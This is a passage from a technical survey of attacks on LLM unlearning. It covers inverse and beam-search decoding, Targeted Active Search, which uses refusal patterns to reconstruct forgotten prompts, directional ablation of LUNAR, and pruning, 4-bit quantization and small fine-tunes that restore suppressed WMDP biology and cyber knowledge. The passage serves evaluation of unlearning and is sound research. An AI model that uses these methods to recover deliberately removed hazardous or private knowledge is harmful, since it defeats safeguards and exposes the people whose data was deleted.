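The NPO loss for one example is then $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta s})$, and its derivative with respect to $s$ is

$$W=\frac{2e^{\beta s}}{1+e^{\beta s}}$$

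The original model is frozen, so $s$ has the same gradient as $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and this $W$ is the weight on the gradient that Zhang and colleagues derived. Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, as did *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025). With this value, $W$ is about 0.54 at a log-ratio of −10 and 0.013 at −50.

The retain term doesn't fade as the push against the answer does, so it can balance the weakening push and the answer can settle somewhere in the middle of the ranking. Then neither the most likely nor the least likely token is the right one. This fits the error on insurance numbers, which was 0.84 with both searches, about what guessing would give.

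The formula alone doesn't guarantee this outcome. Suppose a model gives a nine-digit number a probability near 1, and unlearning lowers it to one in a billion, the level of a random guess. The log-ratio is then about −20.7, and with $\beta=0.1$, $W$ is still 0.22. For a year chosen from 31 possibilities, the guessing level is a log-ratio of about −3.4, where $W$ is 0.83. NPO therefore keeps pushing the answer's probability down after it reaches the guessing level, and for short answers it pushes almost as hard as gradient ascent. The final probability must also depend on the retain term and on when training stops. Lee and colleagues found that NPO can overshoot too. With ordinary training on the retain set, their NPO model made the forgotten news articles almost as recognizable as gradient ascent did, with a separation score of about 0.97.

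NPO's error of about 0.5 on years of birth is close to the 0.49 that random guesses within the range of years would average, so on this measure the NPO model looks much like a model that never learned them. Hu and colleagues instead treat the error as a sign that NPO had not fully erased the years. The error of 0.96 under inverse decoding is not evidence of hidden knowledge either. In the published example, the least likely year was 2070, outside the range that the admissible tokens were supposed to allow, and answers that far off would produce a high error whatever the model had retained.

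### Searching the middle of the ranking

An answer in the middle of the ranking can still be more probable than it should be. To test for this, Hu and colleagues used restricted beam search, which extends each partial answer with admissible tokens at every position and keeps the $N$ most probable results. They compared all $N$ finished candidates with the true answer and recorded the smallest error. As a baseline, they did the same with $N$ random postcodes.

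With ten or more candidates, the beam search on the NPO model consistently came closer to the true postcode than random guessing did. The pattern was similar for insurance numbers. So NPO appears to leave some information behind, although the auditor in this test picks the best candidate by looking at the true answer.

Whether a list of candidates that includes the answer counts as a leak depends on what an attacker can do with the list. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, count an attack as successful if the answer is among a fixed number of candidates. An attacker might be able to try each candidate, as with a password, or use them all at once, such as by writing to several possible addresses. A person who asked for their data to be deleted would also have reason to object if a short list reliably included it. By this standard, it would be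 a serious leak if a beam search found the exact value. The NPO result is weaker because it shows only that the best candidate was closer to the answer than chance.

The random-string baseline is also too easy to beat. An NPO model still retains hundreds of other people's postcodes and may have learned which letters are common in them, which alone could put its candidates ahead of random strings. Running the same beam search on the retrained model would remove this advantage, since that model learned from nearly all the same postcodes.

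NPO's resistance probably doesn't carry over to ordinary prose, where an answer can be worded in many ways. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) tracked where the lost probability went during training. Under gradient ascent, it first moved to likely alternatives, many of them rewordings of the answer, and later collapsed. Under NPO, it stayed in the rewordings. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TOFU in which an NPO model, asked what language a forgotten author writes in, still correctly names English, but in a new sentence. An insurance number can't leak this way because it has no paraphrase.

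### Where inverse decoding applies

The attack works best when the auditor can list every possible answer, as with digits, postcodes, or an invented author's genre (given a list of genres). The auditor can't list every possible explanation of a laboratory technique, and the least likely continuation of a sentence is nonsense whether or not the model knows the technique.

Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because the options supply the list of possible answers. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, records how often the correct option has the lowest probability of the four. In a model without the knowledge, this should happen about 25% of the time. If it happens much more often, an attacker can do well on the test by choosing the option the model ranks last. The check takes almost no extra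 work, and it would catch a failure that is easy to miss from accuracy alone, since accuracy far below 25% can look like especially thorough forgetting. Evaluators also need to move the correct option between positions, as that paper does, because a model may just be avoiding one of the letters.

Inverse decoding, which looks for the least likely tokens, should recover less from methods that stop lowering the answer's probability sooner. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) introduces one that lowers the target token only relative to its closest competitors and leaves the rest of the distribution largely unchanged. The answer should then stay near the top of the ranking, where inverse decoding would miss it but a beam search might well find it.

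In these experiments, the models learned all the private details through repeated fine-tuning on the same short sentences, which the auditor then used in the attack. Knowledge from pre-training is usually spread over many texts with different wordings, and it is unclear whether gradient ascent would make it stand out as clearly. The nearest evidence comes from Patil and colleagues, who deleted facts that GPT-J had learned in pre-training. For each fact, they edited a single weight matrix to make the answer improbable. Their attack decoded each intermediate layer as if it were the last and listed the tokens whose probability rose or fell most sharply from one layer to the next. With 20 candidates per question, it found the deleted answer 25% of the time on one dataset and 44% on another. A sudden drop in probability can thus reveal a pre-trained fact as well, though this attack needs access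 to the model's activations and the answers were single tokens.

Inverse decoding needs no activations, but it needs the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which most commercial interfaces don't return. Some interfaces let customers force the output into a fixed format, such as nine digits. A customer who could also supply the start of the answer could carry out most of restricted greedy decoding without seeing any probabilities. For a closed model, refusal-target training may therefore be easier to attack than gradient ascent, even though inverse decoding recovers more of the insurance numbers when the auditor has full access.

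## Using refusals to find out what was forgotten

Restricted decoding recovers the answer behind a refusal, but the attacker has to know which question to ask. The pattern of refusals can help the attacker find it. If a model answers questions about hundreds of invented authors and declines only those about one, an outsider can guess that someone had that author removed, even if the answers stay hidden. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, give two examples where this would do harm: a clinical assistant that refuses to discuss one patient's HIV treatment, and a legal assistant that refuses to discuss one company's plan to buy another.

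### Refusing where a retrained model would guess

A model that never had the knowledge often doesn't refuse to answer questions about it. In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning on PISTOL, a set of questions about invented sales contracts between companies with random names. When they asked for the date of a forgotten contract, a Llama-2-7B model retrained without that contract made up a date. A Llama-2-7B model that had unlearned the contract through LUNAR, their unlearning method, replied that it could not determine the date. They also measured how closely each reply resembled a set of refusals. For questions about this contract, the retrained model averaged 0.36 and the LUNAR model 0.68.

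Unlearning also leaves other outward traces. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a classifier to tell unlearned models from original ones, and it was right over 90% of the time even on prompts unrelated to the forget set. They studied RMU and NPO, neither of which trains on refusals. Such a classifier shows that a model has forgotten something, but not what. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, could tell whether a given example was in the forget set with up to 99% accuracy, in tests across 258 models and four unlearning methods. Their attacker needs a list of candidate examples, which Au and colleagues aimed to do without.

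### How Targeted Active Search works

In Targeted Active Search (TAS), the attacker can send prompts and read the replies, but has no access to probabilities, weights or the original model. The attacker also has the prompts from the retain set. The attack assumes that the forgotten name still occurs in those prompts, as it would if a developer removed a person's private details and kept the public ones.

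TAS first splits the retained prompts into names and templates. For example, a question about where an author was born gives the author's name and the template "Where was … born?". Many TOFU templates are rewordings of the same question, so Au and colleagues had a language model merge 3,606 templates into 74, then kept the 30 that call for a short factual answer. TAS can then put any name into any template to make a question to try.

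The attack then scores each reply $r$ for how much it looks like a refusal:

$$s(r)=\max\big(s_{\text{phrase}}(r),\,s_{\text{similarity}}(r)\big)$$

The first part is 1 if the reply contains one of a long list of phrases such as "I cannot" or "I don't know", and 0 otherwise. The second part compares the reply's meaning with 21 standard refusals and ranges from 0 to 1. A reply with a score of at least 0.5 counts as a refusal.

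The search has to decide which questions are worth asking. For each name it keeps two counts, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which both start at 1. A refusal adds 4 to $\alpha$ and an ordinary answer adds 1 to $\beta$, because refusals are rare for retained names and so carry more evidence. The current estimate of how suspicious the name is equals

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

If the model declines three of four questions about an author, the estimate for that author is 13/15, or 0.87. If it answers all four, the estimate is 1/6, or 0.17.

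TAS chooses which name to query by Thompson sampling. It draws a random number for each name from a probability distribution (a beta distribution) defined by that name's two counts, then queries the name with the highest draw. It queries suspicious names most often, but a name with few queries has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets the highest draw too. TAS also keeps counts for each template, but a refusal counts against the template, so TAS soon stops using templates that produce refusals whatever the name.

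If the model has been asked only one question about an author and happened to refuse it, that author's estimate is 5/6, or 0.83, nearly as high as the estimate for the author with three refusals in four. TAS therefore reserves a tenth of its queries for a final round that asks the same questions about each of the leading candidates. In PISTOL the target is an ordered pair of companies, and the model also refuses some questions about other contracts involving one of the two. Without the final round, the search identified the right pair in at most 75% of cases, however many queries it had.

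Once TAS has a name, it inserts the name into every template, queries the model with the resulting questions and keeps those that produce strong refusals. The questions it keeps are its reconstruction of the forgotten prompts.

### What the search found

Au and colleagues unlearned one target at a time from Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. They used NPO, LUNAR and DPO, with "I don't know" as DPO's preferred answer. The targets came from PISTOL, TOFU and DUSK. In DUSK, the forget and retain sets overlap in content. TAS identified the right target for every combination of model, method and dataset.

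The next table shows how well it then reconstructed the prompts, averaged over the three models. Recall is the share of forgotten prompts that it found, and precision is the share of its reconstructed prompts that were in the forget set. The last column is ROUGE-1, a standard forgetting score that measures how many words of the true answer appear in the model's reply.

| Method | Dataset | Recall | Precision | ROUGE-1 |
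|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | DUSK | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| DPO | PISTOL | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| DPO | TOFU | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| NPO | DUSK | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| NPO | PISTOL | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| NPO | TOFU | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| LUNAR | DUSK | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| LUNAR | PISTOL | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| LUNAR | TOFU | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The headline figure of 95% of prompts is the average recall on PISTOL. Recall against LUNAR was lower on the other two datasets, probably because its refusals are confined more tightly to the forgotten material, which would also explain the higher precision.

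Recall is a generous measure here because a reconstructed prompt counts as correct if another language model judges that it concerns the same person and general topic as a forgotten one. For example, asking when an author was born matches a forgotten question about whether the author's birth details are documented. PISTOL also reuses fixed question templates across contracts, so an attacker who has found the right pair of companies already has most of the questions. Filling in every template with that pair would give a recall close to 1, and the precision of this simple method would be a useful baseline.

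The figure of 99.7% fewer queries also comes from a comparison with a much larger search than the one TAS performs. On TOFU, TAS stopped after 2,488 queries on average, which Au and colleagues compare with the 804,138 needed to try all 223 names in all 3,606 original templates. But TAS searches only 30 templates. Trying every name in those would take 6,690 queries, and TAS uses about 63% fewer than that.

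The merged templates also seem to explain TAS's advantage over simpler searches on TOFU. UCB, a standard method that favours names with a high average refusal score but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried, found the right author 87.5% of the time, the same as TAS with the original templates. On PISTOL, asking every possible question found the right pair in eight of the nine combinations of model and method (89%). The target was therefore fairly easy to find with several search methods, so the privacy problem doesn't depend on any one of them.

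The main experiments used only one target per dataset, so the 100% comes from three targets. Au and colleagues tested other names when they unlearned two at once, and the forgotten names always ranked highest. But TAS also has to estimate how many names to report, by looking for the largest drop in refusal scores down the ranking. For one pair of TOFU authors, it returned exactly two names in only four of nine runs, and recall for the prompts fell to 0.59. The experiments also didn't include a model that had forgotten nothing, so they don't show how often TAS names a target when there is none. An attacker would need to know this before trusting the result.

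### Forgetting scores and discoverability

NPO on PISTOL shows most clearly that a model can score well on forgetting and still reveal what it was meant to forget. The model's replies shared no words with the true answers, a perfect forgetting score, yet TAS reconstructed 96% of the prompts. Across the nine rows of the table, the correlation between ROUGE-1 and recall is about 0.06. Nine averages are too few to rule out a moderate link, but they give no reason to substitute one score for the other. The other common forgetting score, the probability the model gives the forgotten answer, hardly differed between the three methods.

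This is expected, because the scores measure whether the model gives the answer, and a refusal withholds the answer while signalling that the question is about forgotten material. A low ROUGE-1 score could come from a refusal, a wrong guess or gibberish, and only some of these help the attacker.

One result is hard to explain this way. For DPO on TOFU, ROUGE-1 averaged 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.50. Since the score can't exceed 1, such a wide spread means at least one model still gave nearly complete true answers. A model that answers the forgotten questions shouldn't be refusing them, but TAS found all of the prompts. Perhaps the model answered the original questions and refused the reworded ones. The refusal score could also have counted replies that weren't refusals, because one of its phrase patterns matches any reply that contains "doesn't have", including a plain statement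 that an author doesn't have any siblings.

### Why an NPO model would refuse

Au and colleagues describe NPO as a method that trains models to refuse, although they note in their appendix that it specifies no replacement answer. The forget loss that Zhang and colleagues derived for NPO contains no refusal text, so any refusals must come from somewhere else.

Earlier tests found little sign of such refusals. Asked about the same PISTOL contract, Shen and colleagues' NPO model made up a date, and its replies were no closer to a refusal than the retrained model's. Their NPO model's replies to the TOFU questions were somewhat closer to refusals, but it invented a book of interviews when asked about the author whom Au and colleagues later targeted. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, the source of the ablation results on six versions of Llama, reports that its two NPO models wrote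 text too incoherent to measure refusals.

The NPO models in the TAS experiments must have behaved differently. A model that guesses will get some words right, especially when a question has only two plausible answers, and Shen and colleagues' retrained models scored between 0.26 and 0.34 on ROUGE-1 for this contract. All three NPO models scored exactly 0.00, which suggests that they weren't guessing. They may have been refusing, or producing garbled text that was scored as a refusal.

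NPO lowers the probability of the true answer, and most of that probability goes to replies the model already favoured, so refusal is at least a plausible outcome. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested whether this effect lasts through a whole training run. They trained two small Llama models with NPO on TOFU and recorded the finished models' replies. They then went back to earlier points in training and calculated whether each NPO update made those final replies more likely. It did at every point they checked, so the training pushed steadily toward a particular kind of reply even though the loss doesn't specify one.

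That result doesn't show that the reply has to be a refusal. A chat model that already tends to say "I don't know" about obscure people could well refuse, but a model recently trained to answer every question about contracts with a date or a price seems more likely to give a different date or price than to refuse. Sample replies from the NPO models would help settle which happened here. Without them, TAS's results on DPO and LUNAR are better evidence about refusals than its results on NPO.

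### How LUNAR produces a refusal

LUNAR makes the model treat questions about forgotten material like questions it already declines. Shen and colleagues collect reference prompts that the model declines, either harmful requests or questions about things that don't exist, such as an imaginary country. They compare the model's activations on these prompts with its activations on the forget set.

Let $a(x)$ be the output of the feed-forward part of one chosen layer, and $a_{\text{ref}}(x)$ the same output in the frozen original model. With $D_s$ as the set of reference prompts, the planned shift is

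$$\mathbf{r}=\mathbb{E}_{D_s}\left[a_{\text{ref}}(x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[a_{\text{ref}}(x)\right]$$

In the form that *TULIP* (2026) gives, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LUNAR}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left\|a(x)-a_{\text{ref}}(x)-c\,\mathbf{r}\right\|+\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left\|a(x)-a_{\text{ref}}(x)\right\|$$

The first term moves forget-set activations by $c\,\mathbf{r}$, where $c$ sets the size of the move, and the second keeps retain-set activations where they were. In the basic version, training changes only the output matrix of the layer's feed-forward part. Shen and colleagues choose the layer by checking that the model's replies resemble a plain statement that it doesn't have the information, and don't cite an unrelated reason such as danger.

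Because nothing nonlinear happens between this matrix and the output, Shen and colleagues could solve a least-squares version of the problem exactly. Their solution implies a very simple edit. Let $h$ be the vector that enters the matrix. The change to the matrix must turn $h$ into $c\,\mathbf{r}$ for every forget-set token and into zero for every retain-set token. Leaving aside a small stabilizing term, the best fit is

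$$\Delta W=c\,\mathbf{r}\,\mathbf{v}^{\top},\qquad \Delta W\,h=c\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot h)\,\mathbf{r}$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is a vector whose dot product with $h$ is close to 1 on forget-set text and close to 0 on other text. So $\mathbf{v}$ acts as a detector and $\mathbf{r}$ is what the detector switches on. Unlike RMU's random vector, this one leads to a fluent refusal.

### Removing LUNAR's shift

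LUNAR adds a shift to the original activation without removing it, which makes it a natural target for directional ablation. Shen and colleagues tried subtracting the planned shift, but this failed. They also tried skipping the edited layers, which raised ROUGE-1 on the forgotten contract only to between 0.12 and 0.15.

A researcher later attacked a LUNAR version of Llama-2-7B that had forgotten a PISTOL contract, and measured the shift that training had actually produced. Success was measured as the share of forgotten questions that the model answered correctly in a single sampled reply, judged by word overlap with the true answer. Before any attack, the model answered about 5% correctly.

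The first test compared the edited matrix with the original. The difference between them affected the layer's output almost entirely along one direction, as the least-squares solution predicts. Removing that direction from the output raised the success rate to 100%. An attacker who had the original weights would not need this method, but the test shows that the LUNAR model still held every answer.

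The second test used only the unlearned model. For each of the 32 layers, the researcher took the average activation on forgotten questions that the model refused and subtracted the average on other questions that it answered. The difference was far larger at layer 22, the layer LUNAR had edited, than at any other. The direction found there had a cosine similarity of 0.988 with the one from the first test. Removing the new direction raised the success rate to 45%, a recovery fraction of about 0.42 if the original model answered everything correctly.

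The gap between 45% and 100% is wide for two directions so close together. With a cosine of 0.988, removing the estimated direction completely would still leave about 15% of the shift. In practice, the attack worked best at half strength, and stronger removal produced garbled text. The estimate probably includes some ordinary differences between the two groups of questions, and removing those does damage.

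The same researcher also used reinforcement learning, sampling several replies to each forgotten question and rewarding those that overlapped enough with the true answer. Five passes over the questions raised the success rate from 5% to 60%. The training mostly changed layers before the edited one, which apparently kept the detector from responding. The improvement is weaker evidence that the knowledge had survived, because the rewards depend on the true answers and could have taught the model some of them. Before training, the right answer appeared at least once in 16 samples for only about 30% of the questions. Running the same training on a retrained control would show how much the model learned from the rewards.

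Both attacks targeted a model with one edited layer. Shen and colleagues edited three layers when they tested LUNAR's robustness, and that version may be harder to attack. The blind ablation also needs examples of forgotten questions, but an attacker without any could probably collect them with TAS.

### Honest refusals and hidden targets

Shen and colleagues argue that an unlearned model should say clearly that it can't answer. They call this controllability, and count made-up answers as a failure even when a retrained model would give them. This seems right for users, because a false date in a contract can do more harm than no date. But LUNAR's refusals are not completely honest. In one example, the model says it has no access to an author's literary works. The ablation results on PISTOL suggest this kind of statement may be false, so "I can't answer that" would be more accurate than "I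 don't know".

A clear refusal can do harm if the target is secret. A developer who removes knowledge of dangerous viruses can announce it, and an attacker then learns nothing new from a refusal. But if the target is a patient or a confidential deal, a refusal may reveal what was removed. Making the model behave like one retrained without the target data would hide the target, but the model would then guess instead of refusing.

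Au and colleagues suggest that a defence should make questions about forgotten material indistinguishable from ordinary ones. They doubt that varying the wording of refusals would be enough, because TAS compares meanings as well as phrases and combines evidence from many queries. Refusing a wider range of questions would make the model less useful, and might still leave a visible boundary around the affected subject.

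A better approach may be to make the model reliably decline to answer whenever it lacks the information. A refusal about a forgotten author would then look like a refusal about any obscure one. The TAS experiments offer a little support for this. With the original TOFU templates, the search found the right author in only half of the Gemma runs. Au and colleagues attribute the failures to LUNAR, which made Gemma refuse questions about the forgotten author in much the same way as other questions it couldn't answer. But the protection was weak, since merging the templates brought the search's success rate back to 100%.

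## Undoing the weight change by pruning, rounding or fine-tuning

Most unlearning methods make many small changes to a model's weights. Someone who has only the unlearned model can try to undo those changes without knowing what they are, by deleting some weights, rounding all of them, or training the model a little further. These attacks require much less knowledge of the unlearning method than ablation or inverse decoding. Yet against NPO, fine-tuning on ten harmless examples recovered more of the unlearned knowledge than the attacks Łucki and colleagues adapted from ablation and prompt search.

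### Deleting the weights that suppress an answer

Pruning a weight means setting it to zero. Łucki and colleagues used set-difference pruning, which earlier researchers had developed to study refusals. It looks for weights that matter on forget-set text but not on general questions. An estimate called the SNIP score measures how much a weight $w$ matters:

$$s(w)=\left|\,w\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|$$

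Here $L$ is the loss on the chosen data. The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, so the product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. The attacker scores every weight once on the forget set and once on MMLU, then deletes those that rank high only on the forget set. For example, the attacker would delete a weight that scores 9 on questions about an invented author and 1 on general questions, but keep a weight that scores 9 on both.

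The score ignores the sign of a weight's effect, so a weight that stores a fact and one that suppresses it can both score high. Deleting the highest-scoring weights would probably damage the knowledge in an ordinary model. But in an unlearned model, many of the weights with the most influence on forget-set text are probably ones that unlearning changed to suppress it, so deleting them lets the model give the answer again.

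Łucki and colleagues deleted 0.9% of the weights in their RMU model and 2.0% in their NPO model. Biology accuracy on WMDP rose from 29.9% to 54.0% for RMU and from 29.5% to 40.4% for NPO. MMLU accuracy fell by 0.6 points for RMU and 2.1 for NPO. They had used MMLU to decide which weights to spare, so the damage to other abilities could be larger. Deleting weights can't teach a model biology, so the recovered knowledge must have been in the weights that remained.

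RMU's suppression may be less concentrated than the figure of 0.9% suggests. RMU changes only three matrices, which hold about 2.4% of Zephyr's weights. If all the deleted weights were in those matrices, the attack removed more than a third of the weights RMU had edited. The attack also set each deleted weight to zero instead of restoring its old value, so it lost whatever the weight had contributed before unlearning. This may partly explain why pruning recovered less than ablation.

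In cybersecurity, pruning raised the RMU model to 41.8%, a recovery fraction of 0.95, but raised the NPO model by only 0.4 points. The attack seems to require that the suppression be in weights that general ability doesn't need. RMU's design makes this likely, while NPO can spread its changes through the whole network. The attacker doesn't need to know the training objective or have the original model, and Łucki and colleagues list forget-set data as helpful but not essential. An attacker who knew that the developer had used RMU could limit the search to the three edited matrices.

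### Rounding away a small change

Models usually store each weight in 16 bits. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits, often 8 or 4, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. It requires no knowledge of the unlearning method, and people who download a model may undo its unlearning this way by accident. The simplest version rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

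Here $N$ is the number of bits, and the maximum is over a block of weights. If the largest weight in a block is 0.8, the step is 0.00625 with 8 bits and 0.1 with 4 bits. Suppose unlearning moves one weight in this block from 0.320 to 0.332.

| Precision | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.320 | 0.332 |
| 8 bits | 0.31875 | 0.33125 |
| 4 bits | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Unlearning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, because developers want to protect its other abilities. The MUSE benchmark's experiments, for example, used a peak learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) thirty times lower than the one used to train Llama-3-8B. Rounding the weights to 4 bits erases these small changes, because each weight rounds to the same value before and after unlearning.

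Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this on MUSE in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who introduced NPO.) The table shows how closely each model's continuation of a Harry Potter passage matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | Recovery fraction at 4 bits |
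|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | – |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | – |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 0.18 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 0.72 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 0.66 |
| NPO with KL | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 0.67 |

Rounding to 8 bits changed almost nothing, as expected from the numerical example. The retrained model didn't improve at 4 bits, so rounding did not itself produce the text. The model unlearned with plain gradient ascent still scored zero, but it had also lost all its other measured knowledge. Two other, more elaborate 4-bit rounding methods, which use sample text to limit the error, gave similar results on news articles.

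Zhang and colleagues report that models unlearned using methods with a retain term kept an average of 21% of the forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. The 83% is probably relative to the rounded original model. In their example, gradient ascent with KL goes from 13% to about 89%, which is the rounded unlearned model's score of 75.6 divided by the rounded original's 85.3. Relative to the full-precision original, the same rounded model kept 76%. The rounded original is a sensible reference for testing whether the unlearning survived, but using it overstates how much of the text an attacker gets back.

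The one-weight example is also incomplete, because a weight close to the edge of a rounding interval can cross it after a tiny change. If weights are spread evenly within the intervals, a change of 0.012 has a 12% chance of moving the rounded value by a full 0.1. Rounding therefore preserves the average change over many weights, but as scattered jumps in individual weights. The measured scores are better evidence that rounding nearly cancels the unlearning. On the news articles, gradient ascent with KL scored 33.8 at 4 bits, and the original scored 34.2.

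### Where rounding recovers little

Rounding to 4 bits barely helped on the invented private records. Of the four methods that Hu and colleagues tested this way, the error on insurance numbers fell most for NPO, from 0.87 to 0.84.

They also combined rounding with their decoding attacks and report that this improved recovery. The combination did recover more than rounding alone, but 4-bit rounding mostly made inverse decoding worse. On insurance numbers, it raised the error of inverse decoding from 0.11 at full precision to 0.80 for gradient ascent with KL, and from 0.16 to 0.82 for gradient difference. So an auditor who rounds a model first may destroy the trace that a better attack would have used.

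Hu and colleagues take the weak effect of rounding as a sign that private details behave differently from general knowledge. Larger weight changes could explain it at least as well, since they are more likely to survive rounding, and these unlearning runs used learning rates at least twenty times the peak rate in MUSE. The comparison with MUSE is imperfect because Hu and colleagues trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. An exact nine-digit number may also be easier to corrupt than the general content of a book.

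Zhang and colleagues used larger weight changes as a defence. Their method, SURE, raises the learning rate but updates only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set. With SURE, gradient ascent with KL scored 16.6 on the Harry Potter passages at full precision and 16.4 at 4 bits. But gradient difference with SURE lost all its accuracy on a test of general trivia. NPO with KL and SURE still scored 37.8 on questions about the books, above the retrained model's 28.9, so there was less forgetting for rounding to undo.

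### Fine-tuning on ten examples

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on ordinary text can restore its scores, as Doshi and Stickland had found with 1,000 steps on web text. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on only ten examples from the retain set, which by construction doesn't overlap with the forget set. Biology accuracy rose to 61.6% for RMU, 52.7% for NPO and 57.0% for the model trained with DPO to refuse, while MMLU fell by less than two points. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered fully.

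The table compares this with their other attacks, as recovery fractions on WMDP biology.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal-trained (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, one direction per layer | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Adapted prompt search | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Set-difference pruning | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Only RMU was more vulnerable to a tailored attack than to fine-tuning. NPO's resistance to ablation and prompt search was partly due to shortcomings in those attacks, so it is weaker evidence of deeper unlearning than it seemed. Fine-tuning requires permission to change the weights, which customers of closed models often lack.

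Ten examples from a retain set are unlikely to contain the answers to 1,273 biology questions. With more data, or data closer to the forgotten subject, it is harder to rule out that the model learned the answers again.

### Training on some forgotten facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that allows much more training without this problem. They have the model unlearn a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another, then split those facts at random into two sets, $T$ and $V$. They fine-tune the model on the correct answers in $T$ and measure its accuracy on $V$. If unlearning had removed the facts in $V$, training on $T$ would not improve this accuracy. If the model only suppresses the facts, training on $T$ may stop it from suppressing those in $V$.

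They also define removal exactly. One of their examples asks whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $\theta$ the original weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The information is gone if

$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, nobody could tell from the unlearned weights which year was correct. Gradient ascent fails this standard when it pushes the right answer to the bottom of the ranking, because a different answer would have left different weights.

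Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on random incorrect answers, mainly on Llama-3-8B. Three of their datasets covered knowledge from pre-training: the years of major twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects, and WMDP questions with overlapping items removed. A fourth had random birth years for invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. Each test used 628 facts for training and 157 for measurement. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining, so that the test would not depend on one format.

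On the pre-trained knowledge, all three methods had a recovery rate of at least 88%. This rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Unlike the recovery fraction, it doesn't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. If the original scored 65% and the unlearned model 57%, the rate would be about 88%, but the unlearned model would have only 80% of the original's advantage over chance.

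Retraining still brought back much of the forgotten knowledge when Deeb and Roger increased RMU's strength on the event years until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%. So the retain term is not the main reason the facts survive unlearning.

For the invented birth years, RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rates for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers were below 35%, which is close to guessing if the original model knew nearly all the birth years. A model that had never learned them reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, which confirms that the facts in $T$ reveal little about those in $V$. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to remove. If they are right, benchmarks built on invented facts, such as TOFU, make some unlearning methods look more robust than they would be on pre-trained knowledge.

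But the low rate doesn't prove removal. Hu and colleagues' inverse decoding recovered most of the digits of insurance numbers from gradient difference models, which had also learned the numbers through fine-tuning. Retraining and inverse decoding test for different traces, so neither result implies the other.

Deeb and Roger also tested whether their attack can recover facts that a model suppresses selectively. They taught a model invented birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. Unlearning left the first half unchanged, so it must still have held the information. The retain set contained other people's birth years, so the model had to suppress particular people's birth years rather than all birth years. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years was 35% after unlearning and 83% after retraining.

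The attack could still fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, because uncovering the facts in $T$ would then not uncover those in $V$. Training settings also matter. RepNoise is designed to make harmful fine-tuning harder, but when Deeb and Roger searched more widely over learning rates and training lengths, the RepNoise model reached the same accuracy as the original after fine-tuning.

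### Dominant and minor components

A few general examples can restore facts they don't contain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* explains this by distinguishing between dominant and minor components of the activations. On forget-set text, a few dominant components account for most of the variation, and thousands of minor ones account for the rest.

The paper measures how far the activations extend along each component $k$ at three points: before unlearning ($o_k$), after unlearning ($u_k$) and after relearning ($r_k$). It then computes

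$$\text{recovery ratio}_k=\frac{u_k-r_k}{u_k-o_k}$$

The ratio is 1 if relearning fully reversed the change along that direction and 0 if it reversed none of it. Unlearning changed the dominant components most, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change along the minor components. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all showed this pattern.

The paper also derives an approximate formula for the ratio after $T_r$ steps of relearning:

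$$\text{recovery ratio}_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r}$$

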